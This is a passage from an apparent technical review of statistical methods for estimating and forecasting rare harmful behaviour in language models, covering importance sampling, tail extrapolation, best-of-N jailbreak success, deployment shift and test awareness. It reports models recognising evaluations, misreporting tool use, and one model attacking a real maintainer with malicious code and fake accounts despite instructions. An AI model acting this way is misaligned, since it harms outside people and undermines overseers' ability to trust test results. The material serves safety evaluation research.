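The search is also inefficient when many different responses show the behaviour. If a million harmful responses each have a probability of one in a billion and share no flagged beginning, their total probability is one in a thousand. A search that finds a thousand of them proves only that the total is at least one in a million. Naive sampling works better here, since it would probably produce one of them within a few thousand draws.

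### Failures that the search never reaches

Missing a branch only weakens the lower bound, whereas missing a kind of failure in importance sampling can make the estimate badly wrong without any sign of a problem.

In the earlier example, the bad answers A and B have probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0008. Suppose the proposal model now produces A with probability 0.499 and B with probability 0.001. The weight of A is about 0.0004 and the weight of B is 0.8. In 61% of runs of 500 draws, B never appears. In those runs, the tester sees about 250 copies of A, all with the same weight, and estimates p at 0.0002 with an apparent relative error of 4.5%, although the true value is five times higher. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to 0.0018. The average over many runs is still correct, but most single runs give an estimate that is far too low and looks precise.

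Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows where the error comes from:

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (rn)

Here r is the proposal model's chance of producing a flagged response, and D measures how far it distorts the proportions among flagged responses. The first proposal model has an r of 0.5 and a D of zero. The second has the same r but a D of about 319, so its true relative error is 113%, not much better than the 141% of naive sampling with 500 draws. But the tester has to estimate D from the same draws, and if B is absent from them, D appears to be zero. Yang and colleagues point out that agreement among the observed weights does not show that the proposal model covers failures it has not produced. Their training can make this worse, because making the easy routes to an event more likely makes the other routes harder to discover.

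Splitting can fail in the same way if bad responses start out with low scores. In Weighted Ensemble, suppose a harmless-looking bin has 90% of the probability but gets only 100 of 1,000 places, and one in 1,000 of its responses still ends badly. The 100 places would include such a response about 10% of the time. Naive sampling would draw about 900 of its 1,000 responses from that bin and find one 59% of the time.

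*SCARCE* corrects the estimate for missed failures using labelled examples, so the correction still leaves out any kind of failure that those examples don't include.

A tester can guard against this by drawing some responses from the original model. If a tenth of the samples come from it unaltered, no failure can be more than ten times rarer in the combined sample than in the original model, so no weight can exceed ten. Mixing the two models' probabilities at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, is a weaker safeguard. With equal mixing, a response of 100 tokens could still become 2¹⁰⁰ times rarer. Once the tester has listed the kinds of failure that the proposal model found, the unaltered samples can also bound the combined probability of all other failures, treated as one named behaviour. But showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below one in a million still takes about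 three million samples from the original model.

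## Can rare behaviour be predicted from behaviour that is easier to see?

Most of the methods in the previous section have to find examples of the rare behaviour before they can estimate its probability, but extrapolation does not. The tester measures something common enough to count, fits a pattern to it, and extends the pattern to behaviour too rare to have been observed. This can save many samples, but it assumes that the pattern continues. The tester cannot confirm that from the data, because they do not cover the range being forecast.

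### Two tails that fit the same data

Suppose a tester gives each of 1,000 prompts a danger score. The scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the highest is in the low 80s, and a score of 100 would mean a serious failure. The tester could describe the high scores with a normal curve, in which each further point makes prompts rarer by a larger factor than the last, or with an exponential tail, in which prompts become ten times rarer with every further 10.4 points.

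| Score of at least | Prompts expected in 1,000, normal curve | Prompts expected in 1,000, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 67 | 62 |
| 70 | 23 | 21 |
| 75 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 80 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

A count that averages 67 typically varies by about eight from one sample to the next, so 1,000 prompts are too few to distinguish the normal curve from the exponential tail. Under the normal curve, one prompt in 3.5 million would reach 100 or more. Under the exponential tail, one in 36,000 would, which is 96 times as many. In a million prompts, the tester would expect no failures under the normal curve and about 28 under the exponential tail.

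Ten times as many prompts would usually settle this case, since the expected counts at 80 would then be about 13 and 23. But another curve could match the normal one up to 85 and diverge from it beyond that point.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to study floods and record temperatures, narrows the choice of curve but cannot distinguish between the two here. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into any stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Both curves belong to the same family, called Gumbel. Far enough out, any tail in that family looks exponential over a short stretch, but the stretch from 80 to 100 is too long to use that approximation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the theory's assumptions as mild and notes that its estimators use only the few most extreme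 observations in a sample.

### The most dangerous of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to language models. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send it billions. Jones and colleagues wanted to predict from the small set how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

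Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. These probabilities can differ measurably between queries even if one response to each query doesn't show the behaviour.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. In a set of 1,000 queries, the largest value is roughly Q(1,000), and the tester wants to know, say, Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and can take any value. They assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so that far enough out

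ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Since a share 1/n of queries lies above Q(n), the line amounts to a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here C and k are positive constants from the fit. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies that size by 5/6. One query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴·², and one in a million should have one above 10⁻²·⁹, or about one in 780.

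Ten scores do not determine the line very precisely. Even with the best method for fitting an exponential tail, the slope has a standard error of about a third. Changing k by that much in either direction, with the value at 1,000 queries held fixed, moves the forecast for a million queries from one in 780 to either one in 3,000 or one in 260. This range covers only sampling error, not error from assuming the wrong tail shape.

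The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy. When developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls in a straight line against the logarithm of that power. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation and may follow a similar law. The forecast could still end up too high if, for example, no query of the kind sampled could raise the probability above 1%, because the true curve would then flatten out.

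They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries per substance. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, a method they call log-normal. The two methods make the same two assumptions as the tester's curves above. The table gives the factor by which each forecast was typically off, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

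| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability among 10,000–90,000 queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, with one response per query | 19 | 330 |

The second row shows a real case in which two tail shapes give very different forecasts from the same queries. Underestimating the largest elicitation probability is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the log-normal method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel tail.

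Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the set sizes in the first row, 72% did. Since the typical error there was a factor of 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The method is therefore usually accurate to within a factor of ten, but a tester with only one forecast cannot tell whether it is far off.

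Jones and colleagues also forecast whether some system prompt, out of tens of thousands, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the largest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller (0.14 against 0.18) on questions where no system prompt in the small set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast.

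In another test, the researchers used the forecasts to decide whether to search for dangerous queries with more attempts by a cheap model or fewer by an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the option that was more often correct would have been right 54% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they were extrapolated.

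None of these tests went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on an untested part of the line. The forecast also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the pattern hold by fine-tuning the model. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment, and trains the model so that the forecast from the first holds on the second.

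#### Differences between queries, not between responses

The power law describes how elicitation probabilities vary across queries. It doesn't help the tester find the elicitation probability of a particular query, and the tester must already know that probability for at least the ten most dangerous queries.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This probability leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half. But sampling works only when the worst queries in the small set already produce the behaviour fairly often.

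Importance sampling can supply smaller values. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate elicitation probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests. They fitted an extreme-value forecast to 30% of these estimates and used it to predict how likely the remaining requests were to include one above a given elicitation probability. They report that the forecasts worked, but the test was easy. The second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. And because they split the rewordings at random, with 25 for each original request, almost every original request in the second set also had rewordings in the first.

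### How many more attempts will succeed

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly, changing it slightly each time. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a test with n attempts to predict how many harmful requests will succeed at least once in a larger number of attempts, N. The pass@k estimator described earlier cannot do this because it needs at least k samples to estimate success over k attempts.

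The shortcut of putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is again too low, because it predicts that a request which failed 100 times out of 100 will never succeed. The new method, SABER, instead assumes that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. It fits the curve to the number of successes for each request and then uses

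success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − success in n attempts) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a describes how the curve behaves close to zero. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries, whereas SABER depends on how many requests are almost but not completely safe. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the share that has not succeeded falls from 40% to 16% after 1,000 attempts, so 84% will have succeeded.

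The researchers tried three attack methods on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges and 159 requests. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points and a worst error of six. The shortcut was off by 12 points. In half of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the true rate was above 97%, so a prediction already close to 100% could not be much too low. But SABER also did well when the rate was about 75%.

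Extrapolating to more attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals had a lower success rate on the first attempt than using a model trained to write adversarial text, but a higher success rate by the fifteenth.

A beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every request will succeed eventually. In the example above, it forecasts that 97% of requests will succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. If a tenth of the requests could never succeed, the true figure could not exceed 90%. One hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 50,000. The longest forecasts in the experiments were for 1,000 attempts.

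### From a less safe model back to the original

For a single prompt, there is no spread between queries to extrapolate from. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a series of altered models instead. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each token, they blend the scores that the two models give:

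blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

Here α is a mixing weight, not a chance of error. At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The method, called Logit Path Extrapolation, counts how often each blend complies with the harmful request. It doesn't reweight each response, as importance sampling from an altered model would.

The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the less safe one in steps of 0.05. It draws ten responses at each step and turns back towards the original once at least half comply. On the way back, it draws up to 100 responses per step and stops at the first step where none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

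Suppose 40 of 100 responses comply at α = 0.50, 13 at 0.55, four at 0.60 and none at 0.65. The rate falls about tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so extending this trend to α = 1 gives a forecast of one in 250,000. The measured rates cover one order of magnitude and the forecast extends four more, so the forecast is very sensitive to changes in the small counts. If two responses had complied at 0.60 instead of four, it would be one in 7 million, and if six had complied, it would be one in 35,000.

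There is some reason to expect a straight line. If a single token decides between refusing and complying, and there are only two choices, blending the scores makes the log odds exactly linear in α. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal. But a model may have several ways to reach a harmful answer. If one of them occurred once in 10,000 responses at every α, it would go unnoticed among the four to 40 responses that comply for other reasons. The line would still predict a rate of four in a million, although the true rate would be about 26 times that.

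Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They took the prompts with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 responses and split them into two groups: those with which it complied at least once in 100,000 responses, and those with which it never did. They measured how often the method gave a higher estimate to a random prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Naive sampling needed up to 30 times as many responses to separate the two groups equally well.

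The 30-fold saving shows that the method can rank prompts well enough to pick out which ones to test more heavily. Multiplying every estimate by a thousand would leave that result unchanged, so it is not evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but the version it was compared with drew directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues found useful. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

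### Extrapolating from the model's internal numbers

Research on this problem for language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton defined low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling. Researchers had already studied similar questions for image classifiers.

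In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always picked its most probable token, so all the randomness was in the input. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words in no sensible order, and the rare event was that a particular token came next. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each on about 4.3 billion inputs per input distribution to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities using about 65,000 runs.

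Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs that produce the token. The other two, called activation extrapolation, do not need such an input. They fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculate how often activations drawn from it would produce the token.

The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the list of numbers just before the model's final step into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines the first part from each input with the remainder from every other, so 65,000 inputs give more than four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

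For example, suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large for one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a large first part and about ten have a large second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 produce the token, so the estimated probability is one in a million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. The true probability is one in 1,000 if they are always large together, and zero if they never are. The method chooses uncorrelated parts, but this does not rule out either case.

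If the token depends equally on both parts, about 32,000 inputs are enough for an event with a probability of one in a billion. If it depends on just one part, recombining doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. On the four-layer model, the two forms of importance sampling averaged 1.48 and 1.92, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition averaged 2.16. A simpler method that fits a normal curve scored 2.48, only slightly better than giving every token the same estimate, which scored 2.62. With many more samples, Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved at first but levelled off before it matched importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption caused the remaining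 error, since more data would have removed an error due to chance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did this work, still prefers activation extrapolation. It gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody can reverse. No search will find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling returns zero, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC also hopes to train models to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

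#### A fairer comparison

The ranking in these experiments depended on an adjustment that a tester could not make in practice. Some methods often returned an estimate of zero, which gets an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a formula whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced the score with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could compare the unadjusted estimates. The new score also lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates relative to overestimates. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition usually overestimated probabilities.

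They also added GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to internal numbers drawn from a fitted distribution and scores them by how close they come to producing the token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

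The new method avoids the assumption behind recombining parts of different inputs, but it has to assume a distribution for the internal numbers, and the shape of that distribution's tail again matters. Parulekar and Liu chose one with heavier tails than the normal curve. Using a normal curve made the typical score during tuning about five times worse. The method may also reach combinations of internal numbers that no actual text would produce.

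Even the reference values are uncertain for tokens this rare. A token with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this error was small compared with the errors of the methods. They present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees, and nobody has tested the method on models with more than four layers. They also describe related work by Hilton and others that estimates probabilities without sampling, but only for simple networks with random weights.

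### How long until the first unsafe response

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) does not assume a tail shape, but its forecast is more limited. It considers, for each prompt, the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If responses are independent, this number follows the geometric distribution, and a prompt whose responses each have a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe has a 90% chance of producing no unsafe response in the first 105. The number is still well defined when responses influence one another, as when an attacker learns from each refusal.

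The goal is a lower bound on this number for a prompt the tester has not sampled. A program learns to predict the number from the wording of the prompt, using training prompts with 500 responses each. Its predictions may be poor, so the procedure then calibrates them on a second set of prompts, making them cautious enough for the bound to hold for, say, 90% of prompts.

Checking a predicted wait of 200 responses can take 200 samples. If the budget allows an average of ten per prompt, drawing ten responses to every prompt would leave nearly all the predictions unchecked. The procedure can instead pick one prompt in 20 at random, sample it up to 200 times, and count its result 20 times. The published version varies the chance of selection from prompt to prompt to make the final estimate as stable as the budget allows.

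The guarantee is a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the stated limit holds for at least 90% of new prompts, minus a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The guarantee holds even if the learned predictions are bad, and regardless of how responses to the same prompt depend on each other. It adds the assumption that new prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

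Davidov and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, complete about 99,000 half-finished sentences. A classifier labelled each of the roughly 30 million completions as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of new prompts at every budget they tried. Without calibration, the learned predictions were too conservative on this data but not conservative enough in a simulated example.

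Because the procedure checks its predictions by sampling, its bounds on the wait cannot exceed the number of responses sampled. In this experiment, no bound could exceed 2,400 responses. The 90% figure is also an average over prompts. If a tester treats only the prompts with the longest predicted waits as safe, the bound may fail for far more than a tenth of them.

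## Does a bound measured in testing hold after release?

If a developer samples 10,000 responses from a model and never sees the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 0.0003 per response. After release, users may send a million prompts a day. The bound then allows up to 300 occurrences a day, even if users send exactly the kind of prompts used in testing.

### How much use a clean test can cover

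For some behaviours, even one occurrence would be a disaster. The chance of at least one in N uses is never more than Np, so to keep it below a limit η, p must be at most about η/N. Putting η/N in place of ε in the sample-size formula gives

n ≈ N ln(1/δ) / η

To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour has at most a 1% chance of occurring at least once in a million uses, a tester needs about 300 million samples without the behaviour, or 300 times the number of uses. With only a million such samples, the upper bound on that chance, at the same confidence, is 95%.

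A weaker guarantee takes fewer samples. The developer might only want a low chance that the test comes out clean and the behaviour then occurs in use. With 37 million samples and a million uses, the chance of both is below 1% for every value of p, the behaviour's probability per sample. It is highest when p is about one in 37 million, where the test has a 37% chance of coming out clean and the behaviour has a 2.6% chance of occurring in use. But a model that has passed can still carry a risk above 1%. If p were one in a million, the model would almost never pass, but if it did, the behaviour would still have a 63% chance of occurring in use.

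### When use differs from the test

These figures assume that prompts and responses in use come from the same distribution as in the test. If the distributions differ, a tester can adjust the bound as long as the difference has a known limit, as with a retrained model. If no event is more than c times as probable in use as in the test, the bound is multiplied by c, giving about 3c/n. For example, if 0.5% of users' prompts ask about poisons, compared with 0.1% of test prompts, and nothing else differs by a larger factor, c is 5.

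The total variation distance, d, is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between testing and use. If the tester knows only d, the bound grows from about 3/n to about 3/n + d.

| Clean samples | Bound in the test | Bound in use if c is 5 | Bound in use if d is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00101 |
| 30 million | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0010001 |

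Even a d of 0.001 makes the bound in the last row 10,000 times as high. More samples don't help, because the bound has to allow for the whole difference being bad responses. Suppose one user in 1,000 writes in a language that the test left out, and the model always gives a dangerous answer in that language. Testing will find no dangerous answers, but a million uses will produce about 1,000.

Real failures can be this concentrated. In 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to review 9.2 million records of model activity that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four security incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. A sample of any size would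 have missed all four if it left out this partner's tests.

#### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make a test more like real use by starting from what users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with it.

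They also measured how easily conventional tests can be told apart from real use, by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asking it to classify each one as a test or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The difference for any one event is a lower bound on d, so d is at least 0.93 here. Records that GPT-5.2 did not label as tests made up 94.6% of real use and at most 1.1% of the tests, so c is at least 86. With values like these, a clean result on a conventional test gives almost no guaranteed bound for real use. The model's behaviour may differ much less between tests and real use, because GPT-5.2 classified the records mostly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

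The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. Across 60 comparisons covering three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A tester who had assumed that c was 5 would have been badly wrong. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

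These ratios suggest realistic values for c, but they come from behaviours common enough to count. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set their detection threshold at about three cases per 100,000. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so the study could not measure how the rate of such failures changes after release.

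Real use also varies over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour changed more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of this. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was a strong alternative to simulation. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

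Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's private records. When they repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside tester can therefore roughly forecast common misbehaviour in chat, but the study did not test whether public data works for agents that use tools.

### Users who retry and search

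A user who doesn't get the answer they want can ask again. If 10,000 people each try 100 times, N is a million, and the developer has to count all those attempts when deciding how large the test should be. The same theory applies to retries as long as each attempt is a fresh draw from the tested distribution.

Searching for a prompt that produces the behaviour changes the distribution of prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million always produces the behaviour and the others never do. A test with 300,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of not showing the behaviour, in which case the tester correctly concludes that fewer than one random prompt in 100,000 produces it. But once a user finds the prompt and shares it, it works for everyone. For these users, the behaviour is a million times as likely as in the test. Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment suggests that such differences are realistic,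 since one rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer by a factor of about 300 million.

Automated tools can search for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. UK AISI's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, describes a technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that do this for many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

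A bound can still cover a user who learns from earlier attempts, but only if the chance of success on each attempt is at most p, whatever happened before it. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then at most Np. A sample of ordinary prompts can't establish that this condition holds.

One solution is to treat a whole search as a single sample. If a tester runs an automated attack 299 times, each time with a new request and a fixed budget, and every run fails, the attack's success rate on such requests is below 1% at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to that attack with that budget. UK AISI reports that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, so a user with a larger budget may succeed where the tester's attack failed.

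### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test samples and never shows the behaviour in those. Only the other n(1 − a) samples can reveal anything, so the bound on its behaviour when it does not recognise a test is about

3 / (n(1 − a))

With 10,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.06% if the model recognises half of them as tests and 3% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the samples give no bound.

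Measuring a is difficult. Testers often look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

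Recognising a test may also make little difference to what a model does. In some experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed its rate of covert actions, but in similar experiments on reasoning models with public weights, the effects on answers were small at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. This was reasonable, since the evaluator could not tell how many of its samples reflected how the model would behave after release.

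#### The UK AISI incident

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the safeguards that come with generally released models. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, after describing the people it was targeting as simulated.

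Here a model wrongly treated real people as part of a test and behaved worse. Models can make this mistake outside testing too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

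For a study that UK AISI published in October 2026, researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on each one several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for why it held back.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
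|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

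Each model was tested on only 100 different challenges, so the 95% bound for new challenges of the same kind is about 3% for both. If every run were an independent draw, the two clean results would give tighter bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5.

Neither bound is safe to apply to real use. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where there are fewer. Opus 5.5 and the other newer Claude models recognised that the challenge was a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

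The high rates are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the tool results as made up in 89% of runs, and the model might have acted differently if it had treated them as real. Mythos 5's output did this in fewer than 10% of runs, so its 60% rate is better evidence of how it would behave in a real challenge of this kind. That rate doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, where most tasks don't involve hacking.

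The results for GPT-6 Astra also show how much a comparison between models can depend on the test. In its system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's challenges, however, it attempted deliveries more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can hold because they come from different distributions of tasks.

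Asking a model what it would do also changes the distribution. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before its attack, using a summary of its earlier work. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The more of this information they added, the more often the model correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to. Even if the model had answered every question about harm correctly, its answers would have given no useful bound on what it did while working.

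### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to complete several stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Agents rarely complete every stage, so testers may divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a test proves about an agent that can keep trying after release.

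Their example uses results that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. Two early Gemini models each attempted a task with four milestones, ten times per milestone, and failed every time. If the agent has the same success rate, p, at every milestone, the 40 failures limit p to 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is p⁴, or about one in 16,600. (Unequal success rates that fit the record equally well give a smaller product.)

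Suppose the agent now makes B attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and such a run can start at B − 3 points. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185, the most this method can certify from the 40 failures.

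If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, a failure uses up only one attempt. It then needs any four successes among its B attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, the chance of that is 0.8% for 10 attempts and above 1% for 11, so the same 40 failures support a 1% limit for at most 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, the agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 0.01% over a million attempts, again with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, the tester needs about 1,200 failures if every failure resets the task and about 16 million if progress is kept. Some tasks are in between, with checkpoints that save progress after certain milestones. For these tasks, the tester has to focus on the longest stretches between checkpoints, because over many attempts the agent will almost certainly get through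 the short ones.

These savings come from multiplying small probabilities, which requires the strong assumption that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is no higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between test and use the transport assumption and stress that the test does not check it. They also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone.

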